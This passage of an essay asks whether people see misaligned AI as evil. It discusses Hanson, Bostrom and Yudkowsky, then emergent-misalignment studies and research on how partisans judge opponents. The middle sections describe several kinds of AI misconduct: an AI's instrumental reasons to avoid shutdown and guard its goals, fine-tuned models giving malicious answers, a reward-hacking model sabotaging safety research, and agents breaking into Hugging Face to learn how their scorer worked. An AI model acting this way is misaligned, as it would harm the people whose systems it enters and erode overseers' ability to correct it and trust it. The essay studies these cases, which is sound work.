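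This partly supports Hanson. Anyone who condemns AIs because they can't be trusted with absolute power over the future is applying a test that most humans would also fail. But people apply that test to humans too, which is why they have constitutions and courts. Carlsmith suggests that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. People with different values have lived together without knowing what any of them would do with absolute power. Someone can fear that AI could upset this balance without believing that its values are worse than a human stranger's.

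### Whether AIs would take the same side

Dividing the world into "us" and "the AIs" suggests that the AIs would act together. A commenter on Carlsmith's first essay argued that he had overlooked Hanson's objection to this assumption. Clever people could in principle combine to overpower everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might also divide along other lines, with humans and AIs on each side. Anyone organising a revolt would have to tell others about it, and any of them might expose the plan. An AI trained to catch deceptive AIs has no obvious reason to side with them just because they are all AIs.

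The comparison with clever people is weakest for copies of a single model. Whether copies would cooperate depends on their goals. Copies that each aim to get resources for themselves are rivals, like Anna and Ben, but copies that all aim for a world with more paperclips, no matter who makes them, have good reason to work together.

Disunity among AIs might not protect humans either. Another commenter thought that without many reliably aligned AIs, the outcome could look much the same to humans even if the AIs formed no coalition. European colonial powers fought each other and made alliances with local peoples, yet many of those allies lost their land. Carlsmith imagines a world of competing AIs, some devoted to staples and others to drawing pins, and asks whether the humans in it are still alive. If humans had almost nothing to trade and could not defend themselves, the AIs might settle their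 differences without involving them.

Even so, a person's life doesn't get worse just because most powerful agents have other values. A reader of Carlsmith's second essay pointed out that population growth also fills the world with people who don't share one's values, and reduces one's share of power. Yet few people would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader added that AIs could still be dangerous if they were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or naturally inclined to unite against humans.

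Hanson fears that othering could itself create a conflict. In the Quillette essay, he describes othering as an attempt to present a united front by refusing to trade or negotiate with outsiders the way people do with each other. He warns that if people enslave AIs that can resent it, the AIs may revolt, and he thinks fear is the most likely reason people would refuse to free them.

### From descendants to successors

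Hanson returned to the argument after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. As he summarises it, the book argues that nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that by the same reasoning, we should prevent our human descendants from existing, because they will also change in unpredictable ways and become more powerful than we are.

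Some of the people Hanson spoke to answered that AIs would change faster than humans. He sees no reason to care about clock time and would measure change against how much the creatures involved experience. But clock time matters a great deal to the people who have to live through the change. Hanson himself had written in 2023 that if culture changed as much in a decade as it now does in a thousand years, older minds could not count on living out a peaceful retirement.

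When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, readers disagreed about how unpredictable trained minds are. One argued that a taste for sweeteners is easy to foresee, because humans evolved a crude detector for sugar that sweeteners also trigger. Another replied that nobody could have foreseen poetry, chess or monasticism. A third quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to domesticated dogs. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by deciding which of them reproduce, and humans still decide which AIs to develop and release. Boudry's analogy supports Hanson's optimism only as long as humans keep making those decisions, and it weakens Hanson's comparison of AIs to human descendants, whom nobody breeds for friendliness.

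In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), Hanson goes further and says that AIs will literally be our descendants. He says they will inherit much from us, change their priorities and win their conflicts with us, as descendants always have, unless we acquire unprecedented powers over them. But he also says, in the Info-Tech podcast interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humanity, and that he wants property rights to survive the transition. He puts little weight on whether the future shares his culture, provided that those who live in it find their lives about as meaningful as people always have. He most fears a world government that stops civilisation from growing.

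Others welcome AI successors more openly. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI or to augmented humans was inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said people can choose to see these beings as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. But his argument is about what will happen, and it would apply equally to cruel successors. Whether people should be proud of their successors surely depends on what those successors are like.

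Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher whom Hanson spoke to in 2023, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. At a symposium he held on the idea in New York, described in Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said that most people in the room disagreed. But a standard of worthiness implies that some successors would fail it, so Faggella can't regard all fear of being replaced as prejudice. Hanson's episode of Faggella's podcast was titled *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. A population of staple-making AIs could be well adapted to its circumstances, so being adaptive isn't enough to make a successor worthy.

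Even a worthy successor would not have to replace anyone. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an engineered forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. The essay strongly favors creating such a forest, but not replacing all the others with it. A person can be attached to existing things without thinking the alternatives are bad. This is a kind of partiality, and it resembles the attachment without hostility that Brewer described.

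Some critics look for hidden motives among those who welcome succession. On Vox's podcast The Gray Area, Samuel traces their vision to old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, so ideas that present human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable tend to spread because they relieve the pain. This is the same kind of argument as Hanson's, aimed at the other side, and it has the same weakness, since people may find an idea comforting and also have good reasons for it.

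In *Import AI 431* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also suspects wishful thinking. He recalls being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he writes, the light reveals real creatures, powerful and somewhat unpredictable, and many people badly want to believe that they are only clothes. Hanson also sees AIs as more than objects, since he expects them to have values and experiences of their own. He would ask Clark why unpredictable machines should frighten us more than unpredictable grandchildren, and Clark could answer that we have thousands of years of experience with grandchildren.

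## The view that a misaligned AI is dangerous without being evil

Many people who fear misaligned AI expect it to be very good at pursuing a goal that takes no account of people. They think this would make it dangerous, even though they don't expect it to hate anyone. If so, the LessWrong commenter is wrong to suppose that they must regard a misaligned AI as evil.

The best-known defence of this position is Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued for two theses, one about what an intelligent agent could want and one about what it would do to get it.

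### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, so a mind's position on one does not fix its position on the other. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A machine could have superhuman skill of this kind and use it only to calculate the digits of pi, count the grains of sand on an island or make as many paperclips as possible. A machine with the last of these goals is known as a paperclipper or paperclip maximiser.

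Bostrom argues that a very intelligent AI could still have a goal like making paperclips, though many people feel it would notice that the goal isn't worthwhile. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it. But the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, books all his dental work for Tuesdays so that he doesn't have to pay for anaesthetic.

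Bostrom treats moral knowledge in the same way. Even if objective moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them wants to act on them, a machine might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them. The thesis would be easier to defend if Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't need to assume this.

He also warns against giving machines human motives, using an example from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that even a giant insect would be attracted to the same women they were. Evolved social animals can also be expected to feel loyalty to their group and resentment of cheats, but an AI need not have either motive. Someone who imagines an AI that hates humanity may be making the same mistake of giving it a human motive.

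The thesis is only about what is possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom allows that they might deliberately build a machine that values human welfare, but he thought one with a simple goal would probably be easier to build. Developers have since begun training models on vast amounts of human writing, and a mind that cares only about pi now looks like a less natural starting point.

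### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

Wanting paperclips is not in itself a threat to anyone. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains how it could become one. Some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final goal, so agents that want very different things are likely to pursue the same ones. He discusses five, and the paperclip maximiser would have a reason for each:

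- It will make no more paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay running.
- It will make fewer if someone changes its goal to staples, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
- It will plan better if it becomes more intelligent and better informed.
- It will produce more if it has better technology.
- It can turn matter and energy into paperclips, or into machines for making them, so it has a reason to acquire as much as it can.

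None of these aims is about people. People are relevant to the machine because they might switch it off, and because their bodies, farms and cities contain material it could use. Such a machine would cooperate with people as long as doing so served its goal. Once it expected to do better by destroying them, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its goal would be the same before and after, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe. People and the machine would be enemies in Hobbes's sense.

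A modest goal might not make an AI safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use spare resources to keep checking that there were 32, and build more equipment to check more thoroughly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would go on as long as it had no better use for the resources.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis. An agent may have a reason to change its final goals, for example if others will only trade with it once they can see that it values keeping its promises. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. A superintelligence without rivals has the clearest reason to expand without limit. An agent with rivals of similar power may lose more than it gains by taking more, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such agents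 would behave. Hanson expects many AIs to live under a common legal system, which would make the argument much less alarming.

The argument also assumes an agent that plans far ahead and pursues its goal without restraint, so it applies little to a program that answers one question and stops. Bostrom concludes that a machine that fits the assumption would be extremely harmful, but he does not suppose that it bears anyone ill will.

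### Yudkowsky on enemies who aren't evil

Yudkowsky had already argued against the idea of evil enemies in *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* (2007). He begins with correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute people's actions to their character and overlook their situation. He thinks this bias becomes much stronger when an action offends us, and we then imagine the enemy as what he calls a mutant, with an inborn disposition to do evil. He argues, for example, that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did not hate freedom, that they believed they were doing right, and that they might have become police officers if they had grown up somewhere else.

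He argues that if only mutants did monstrous things, such things would be rare, and history shows that they are not. An enemy is therefore more likely to have an ordinary disposition and unusual beliefs about the situation. People prefer to think their enemies are innately abnormal, he says, because each side in a conflict welcomes any argument against the other, and someone who corrects a false accusation looks like a traitor. This explanation is close to DeScioli's view that people condemn their opponents to gather allies.

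Yudkowsky thinks people may still fight an enemy who means well. The passengers of United Flight 93 had no duty to stand aside just because the hijackers meant well. In his view, a person may have to kill someone who could have been a friend in another world, and should see that as a tragedy.

Yudkowsky's essay makes a good case that people who do terrible things are seldom monsters, but it doesn't show that they are never evil. It allows for true psychopaths, and an ordinary person can also do what he knows to be wrong, which Kant thought was how people usually do evil. The essay's main argument doesn't extend to AI, because it relies on how much human beings have in common, and an AI might have very little in common with them. An AI could easily be a mutant in Yudkowsky's sense. But he also argues that people can decide to stop an agent without first deciding that it is evil, and that does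 apply to AI.

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a parable about a species that lives to sort pebbles into correct heaps. The Pebblesorters cannot say what makes a heap correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29. They once admired heaps of 91 but have since scattered them all, and they fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher showed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The reader can work out that they approve of prime numbers, though they have not worked this out themselves. Neither 91 nor 1,957 is prime, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

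The Pebblesorters are about to build AI. A few of them, the Heap Relativists, warn that it might prefer heaps of 8. The rest find this absurd. They argue that smarter creatures have always built better heaps, so a superintelligence would see that 8 is wrong, and any mind too stupid to see this would be too stupid to be a threat.

Yudkowsky wants readers to notice this mistake in the Pebblesorters and then recognise it in people who expect a superintelligence to discover what is good and do it. The parable also makes it hard to confuse having different goals with being evil. A Pebblesorter would think a human who builds no heaps has wasted her life, but she is not evil, and neither is a machine that builds heaps of 8.

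A reader objected that a superintelligence ordered to make "correct" heaps would soon realise that its makers meant primes, and so would never build a heap of 8. This is true only if the machine's goal is to do what its makers mean. The parable mentions an AI whose goal is to build heaps of 91. It could learn all about its makers' preference for primes and still build heaps of 91.

A second objection is harder to answer. Another reader wrote that nobody believes there is a right way to sort pebbles, but that if there is an absolute morality and AIs are clever enough to find it, they will find it and rule us by it. The parable can't refute this, because it relies on a value that the reader already considers pointless. Bostrom's suggestion that a brilliant planner might lack the capacity to grasp moral truths is a better reply. A third reader accepted Yudkowsky's warning because, although he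 thought morality might well be objective, he had never believed that every mind could discover it.

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate some points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. In it, a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat most of their own young and consider this the essence of goodness. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, calls their civilisation "undeniably moral" and observes that the human crew have surprising trouble saying why eating babies is wrong. The Super Happy People have abolished their own suffering and want to alter everyone else's minds so that they don't suffer either.

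The humans want to stop the Baby-Eaters for the sake of the children. But the Super Happy People, who are far more powerful than the humans, are just as horrified that human children feel pain, which puts the humans in the Baby-Eaters' position. Yudkowsky wrote one ending in which humanity accepts the alteration, and another in which the humans cut off the Super Happy People by destroying a star, which kills billions of humans.

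The story shows that a conflict can be catastrophic without a villain, though it can't prove that such aliens could exist, and these ones are sincere because Yudkowsky wrote them that way. It also shows that the agents with the worst goals are not necessarily the most dangerous. The Baby-Eaters' goal is dreadful by human standards, but the threat to humanity comes from the Super Happy People, who want to end suffering, as many people would say they do too.

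### Models that turned malicious

These examples are all imaginary, but some real language models have become misaligned in a way that looks much more like villainy. Betley and colleagues described them in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 examples. In each, a user who seemed to know little about programming asked for help with Python code, and the model replied with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised the Nazis or gave malicious advice. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, recalls in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI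 personas, and subliminal learning* (2026) that the model suggested sleeping pills as a cure for boredom. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each.

They had another model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. Evans describes the result as a mixture in which the old helpful character sometimes appears and other characters sometimes replace it.

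Two control conditions help identify the cause. When the researchers removed the security holes from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also largely disappeared when they kept the holes but had the user ask for them for a computer security class. The code in this second condition was just as insecure, so insecure code alone can't explain the change. The difference lay in what the reply implied about its writer, who was now teaching a student rather than sabotaging a beginner by hiding flaws in the code.

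At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Only the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to someone who needed money quickly. Training on subtle errors made the model slightly more misaligned than training on absurd ones.

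Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Expressing a desire for more power did not count, so a system that pursued a goal of its own without showing malice could pass their test. Researchers in this field thus often use "misaligned" to mean something much closer to "evil" than to "having goals that conflict with someone's".

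The effect is also less reliable than the original study suggests. The insecure code had much less effect on weaker models. In Nadaf's repeat of the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the educational version of the code produced misaligned answers at least as often as the plain version (4.5 to 8 per cent of cases, against 1.8 to 5.2). *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on bad advice, half of it diluted with ordinary conversation, and only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 per cent.

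Diluting harmful training data with normal data may hide the problem without removing it, though. Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood also contained something poisonous. The model then gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

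### The character behind the answers

According to Evans, a chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant, and fine-tuning changes what that character is like. An assistant that secretly sabotages a beginner's code might be malicious in general, or it might be kind and honest about everything except Python. Human writing contains many people of the first kind and hardly any of the second, so the first is the more likely guess. Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can learn a narrow habit without changing their other behavior.

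Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. They picked out the features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one responds strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like what the researchers call "a comically evil character", and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm. In a related experiment, a model occasionally referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

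Nadaf's results suggest that the change draws on something already in the model. He had a model read the same replies twice, first with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one that described the speaker as careful, so any difference in the model's activity came from the description. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern of activity during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. But Nadaf tested only one model, and blocking the activity also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour.

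The character may come from stories. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected with these features, and found recurring narratives about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers derived from the same material did. Perhaps a model can be trained on stories about villains without becoming misaligned, unless the training has the assistant speak as a villain.

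*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an additional explanation, called *persona-model collapse*, in which the training shifts the model towards dark characters and also damages its handling of characters in general. The paper investigates this by having models fill in a questionnaire about morality in many different roles. If this is right, some of the apparent malice is a sign that the model's handling of characters has broken down.

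### Malice, or a habit of grouping wrongs together

The same kind of training can also produce characters who aren't wicked. Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned a model to give birds names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. It sometimes began to answer as if it lived then, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about Hitler's life and tastes, such as his favourite composer, each harmless and true of many other people. The model started to call itself Hitler and express his political views. In both cases the model behaved as though it had inferred what sort of person would give the answers it was trained on, and then answered other questions as that person would.

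On this view, a misaligned model's villainous character is also a fairly crude inference from its training. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to maths questions can produce some misalignment, and fine-tuning it to recommend notoriously bad films can do so to a smaller degree. A bad film and a bank robbery have little in common except that people call both bad. But people who write about villains usually give them several faults, so a model trained on this writing learns to associate those faults with each other.

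If this interpretation is right, language models have learned from human writing to associate one kind of bad behaviour with the rest, whether or not people see every misaligned agent as evil. A small departure from good behaviour can then turn into the general wickedness that the commenter says people already imagine in misaligned agents.

The results make the orthogonality thesis a poor guide to what language models will be like, because traits in these models tend to occur together. They do not refute the thesis, since a model that sabotages code but is otherwise kind remains possible. Evans expects good traits to occur together too, so that training a model on narrowly ethical behaviour would improve its conduct elsewhere.

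The models may not be malicious in the way a person can be. A person who wanted to hurt people would not usually help nine of them and then try to hurt the tenth. Some of the answers read like jokes, though Evans thinks the praise of Hitler often seems sincere. The malice is also easy to remove, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it by fine-tuning the misaligned model on fewer than 200 examples of correct code or correct health advice.

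Misalignment can affect what a model does as well as what it says. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat to get a high score. As it learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways. When they had it work on real software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the project, though nobody had trained it to do that.

Evans's current guess is that most of a language model's sophisticated behaviour comes from its characters and that there is no hidden, alien agent underneath. If so, a model playing a malicious character may be unlike an actor playing a murderer, who has a life and wishes of his own apart from the role. Whether the model's behaviour amounts to malice would then depend on how stable the character is, and one that appears in a fifth of the answers or fewer is not very stable. A model that kept to the character in every situation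 and planned accordingly would be much harder to describe as merely playing a part.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. The attack was far more serious than a chatbot's praise for dictators, but the motive does not appear to have been worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August after a brief independent investigation that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, and to care less about stealing the answers.

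That motive includes no ill will towards Hugging Face. A student who breaks into a school office to find out how examiners award marks has no grudge against the school, but he has still broken in. The Hugging Face case fits Bostrom's argument better than it fits the villain theory. An agent that wants a high score, or anything else that depends on the score, has a reason to learn how the scorer works, and it will use other people's property to do so unless something holds it back.

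METR's conclusion is tentative, as any conclusion about such agents' motives has to be. Investigators can look at what agents do and the reasoning they write down, but Evans warns that written reasoning does not always reveal an agent's motives. He also suspects that when models cheat for rewards, the drive to do so is not fully part of the assistant's character. That would make the attack different from the experiments on insecure code. But the difference may not last, because Anthropic's model began by cheating for a score and ended up sabotaging its makers' research.

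### Which judgements the cases support

Evans applies the word "evil" to indifferent systems as well as malicious ones. "There's many ways to be misaligned, to be evil," he told his interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi. His examples were a pro-Nazi system and an amoral one that wants to make paperclips and doesn't care about people at all. He was making a practical point. If a billion people use a chatbot every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour could hurt a lot of them, whatever the cause. But his sentence gets from "misaligned" to "evil" as fast as the commenter's does, and the cases support different judgements:

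| Case | Its goals differ | Its success would be bad for people | Its goals are bad | It is evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it pursues them without limit | Only if indifference is enough |
| Baby-Eaters | Yes | Not for humans | Yes, by human standards | No, they believe they are doing right |
| Super Happy People | Yes | Yes, for anyone who wants to stay human | Disputed | No |
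| GPT-4o after training on insecure code | Yes, in some of its answers | Yes | Yes, as it states them | It imitates an agent that is |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, for Hugging Face | Not in themselves | Not on the motive METR reported |

The paperclip maximiser is the hardest to place in the last column. It doesn't want to harm anyone, but people also call an agent evil if it knows its act is wrong and doesn't care. A superintelligence would certainly know that humans consider it wrong to kill them for their atoms. It is less clear whether this amounts to knowing that the act *is* wrong. Philosophers ask the same question about psychopaths, some of whom can state moral rules accurately but are unmoved by them. Anyone who thinks psychopaths are evil has no obvious reason to judge the maximiser differently. Kant's account, however, suggests that psychopaths lack a capacity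 that other people have, and those who accept this will see the maximiser as more like a flood, which is dangerous but not evil.

The maximiser is equally dangerous whether or not it is called evil, but real malice would change how people could protect themselves. An indifferent agent does harm only when harm is useful to it, so people can try to ensure that it gains more by leaving them alone. An agent that wanted people to suffer would be willing to give something up to hurt them.

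## Whether people see those with other goals as evil

None of the studies discussed here cleanly tests whether people see an agent as evil for not sharing their goals, which would require changing only that factor. Participants answered questions about criminals, political opponents, and imagined tribesmen and aliens, so each study tests only part of the question.

### The myth of pure evil

Roy Baumeister described reasoning very close to what the LessWrong commenter attributes to humanity: we are good, you are our opponents, evil is the opposite of good, and so "you must be evil". This confuses an opponent with an opposite. Anna and Ben are opponents over the stream, but both may be decent people.

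Webster and Saucier (2013), in *Angels and Demons Are Among Us*, set out the eight beliefs that Baumeister thought made up the myth of pure evil. According to the myth, an evil person:

- harms people deliberately
- does so mainly for pleasure
- attacks innocent people who have not provoked him
- threatens peace and order
- comes from outside, and often looks or speaks differently from his victims
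- was born evil or has become so permanently
- has an inflated opinion of himself
- cannot control his anger.

Psychologists usually define evil more narrowly, as deliberate harm out of proportion to any provocation. Someone can believe that this kind of evil exists without accepting the myth.

To measure how strongly people believe in pure evil, Webster and Saucier wrote 65 statements and asked two groups of American psychology students, each of more than 200, to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. They kept the 22 statements whose ratings were reliably correlated in both groups, such as "There is no point in trying to reform evil people."

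Across five studies, average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.1, close to the midpoint of 4. Individual students' scores varied a good deal, with about two-thirds probably falling between 2.5 and 4.7 in the last study. These differences were also fairly stable. When 57 students answered twice, about two months apart, their two scores correlated at 0.63. Some people largely accept the myth and others largely reject it, which counts against the commenter's claim that humanity always thinks this way.

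However, the scale doesn't show whom the students had in mind. A student could agree with every statement about evil people and still think such people are very rare.

Webster and Saucier also wrote several statements to capture Baumeister's idea that evil comes from outside, but they left all of these out of the final scale because agreeing with them did not go reliably with the other beliefs. Some students may have been unwilling to admit to a low opinion of outsiders, but it seems that people can believe firmly in pure evil without expecting to find it among those unlike themselves.

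Students who believed more strongly in pure evil tended to favour harsher treatment of criminals and foreigners. They were more likely to support the death penalty, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.31 in the first two groups, and less likely to support rehabilitation. In a later study of 132 students, they were more supportive of torture (0.25) and of attacking other countries pre-emptively (0.42). The link with prejudice against Muslims and Iranians was weaker, at 0.18, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. They were no less supportive of diplomacy than other students.

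These correlations can't show that the belief causes the harshness. People who favour severe punishment might adopt a view of criminals that justifies it. All the students also attended one university in the American Midwest, near a large military base, which may have affected their views on war.

### Demonising criminals

Demonising means seeing a particular person as the embodiment of evil. Van Prooijen and Van de Veer (2010), in *Perceiving pure evil*, tested whether people do this more when they have something else on their minds. Participants memorised either an easy or a difficult telephone number, then evaluated a criminal who had murdered a young woman or, in a second experiment, kidnapped a child. How closely the description of the criminal matched the popular image of an evil person affected demonising mainly when participants were trying to remember the difficult number.

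People therefore seem to rely more on a stereotype of evil when they can't give a case their full attention. In Miazek and Bocian's experiments, by contrast, a distracting task did not consistently strengthen self-interest bias. If both results are right, people may correct a hasty judgement that someone is evil more readily than one that favours themselves.

How harshly people want to punish a criminal may depend more on their belief in pure evil than on the criminal's traits. In an experiment reported in *Demons are everywhere* (2015), participants recommended harsher punishment for a criminal with stereotypically evil traits, because they saw him as more wicked and threatening. But those who believed more strongly in pure evil recommended harsher punishment whether or not he had these traits, and this belief predicted punishment better than his traits did.

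These experiments show that some people readily demonize criminals, but the criminals had done something terrible. The commenter's claim is about agents whose only fault may be that they have different goals. Political opponents are a closer comparison, since most have done nothing worse than vote for another party.

### Love, hate and blatant wrongs

According to *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, Democrats and Republicans wrongly assume that love motivates their own side and hate motivates the other, a pattern that Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges described in 2014. This is some of the best evidence for the commenter's claim, because someone who hates you may well want to hurt you. But hatred normally has a target and a reason, so a Republican might think that Democrats hate him for his religion without thinking that they enjoy hurting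 people in general.

Each party also greatly overestimates how much the other dislikes and dehumanises it. This leads its members to dislike and dehumanise the other party in return, which can help make the other party hostile.

Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, studied acts that almost everyone condemns, such as embezzlement and child pornography. In one survey, 346 Americans judged seven such acts and guessed how other people would judge them. On average, they called 6.60 of the seven immoral and expected a typical member of their own party to condemn 6.62, but a typical opponent to condemn only 5.28.

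In a second survey, 700 Americans estimated what percentage of each party found such acts acceptable. Their average estimate was 22.8 per cent for the other party and 13.2 per cent for their own. The researchers offered half of the participants 50 cents for accurate answers, in case people were just using their answers to insult their opponents. The offer lowered estimates for the other party by about 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

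Believing that nearly a quarter of the other party tolerates such acts means thinking very badly of that party, but it also means believing that more than three-quarters of its members condemn them. Participants also overestimated acceptance in their own party, though by less. In Scientific American, members of the research team describe a common belief that "we" are fighting for goodness while "they" are working for evil, but the views they found in their survey are much milder.

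The tendency also seems to vary over time. Puryear and colleagues collected nearly 5.9 million posts that 5,806 politically active Twitter users wrote between 2013 and 2021, and counted words such as "thief", "sociopath" and "pedophile". In 2013, these words were no more common in posts about political figures and groups than in other posts, but they later became more common. The two parties already had different goals in 2013, so that difference can't fully explain the change. But a word count can't distinguish a baseless insult from a report of a conviction, and people may not believe everything they post.

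Participants' low opinion of their opponents was easy to improve. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a political opponent called Jeff condemned six of the obvious wrongs. These participants dehumanised Jeff less and were more willing to engage with the other side. In another experiment, such information about one opponent also reduced dehumanisation of the whole opposing party. Yet 80 per cent of the 99 people the researchers asked beforehand thought it would make no difference.

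In Baumeister's myth, an evil person is permanently evil and nothing he says should count in his favour. People who change their minds after learning one unremarkable fact about a stranger evidently don't see their opponents this way.

### Why people call opponents stupid

When someone does something that seems obviously bad, an observer can conclude that he doesn't know any better or that he doesn't care. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested which explanation partisans prefer. They began with the columnist Charles Krauthammer's remark that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil.

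In the first study, 304 liberals and 177 conservatives rated how many people in each group fitted 12 descriptions, from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Six descriptions were about lack of intelligence, such as "illogical", and six were about immorality, such as "have bad intentions". The average rating of opponents was 4.44 for lack of intelligence and 3.67 for immorality. Contrary to Krauthammer's remark, both liberals and conservatives thought their opponents more stupid than evil. Three further studies, including one with a representative sample of Americans, confirmed the result.

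But participants still thought their opponents were somewhat immoral. They rated their own side at only 2.46 for immorality and the other side 1.2 points higher. The difference was 1.7 points for lack of intelligence. Several of the moral descriptions are also much weaker than "evil", since someone who doesn't care about others, for example, may just be selfish.

Hartman and colleagues give two reasons why people might think their opponents foolish rather than wicked. One is naive realism, which leads people to assume that anyone who disagrees with them must be missing something. The other is that people tend to think others are good deep down, even members of groups they dislike. They also cite research in which liberals and conservatives explained each other's ideology more by outside influences than by choice. This finding is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's suggestion that people imagine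 their enemies as mutants with an inborn disposition to do evil.

Opinion polls give conflicting results. In a Pew poll, 55 per cent of Republicans said that Democrats were more immoral than the average American, and 36 per cent said that they were more unintelligent. Among Democrats, 47 per cent said that Republicans were more immoral and 38 per cent that they were more unintelligent. In an Axios poll, however, both parties chose "ignorant" more often than "evil" to describe the other. Hartman and colleagues object that "the average American" is an unclear standard when about half of Americans belong to the other side. This problem affects Pew's questions about morality and intelligence equally, so it doesn't explain why more people called the other party immoral than unintelligent. The polls may differ because Pew asked about immorality and Axios offered the word "evil", which people may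 hesitate to use even for opponents they readily call immoral.

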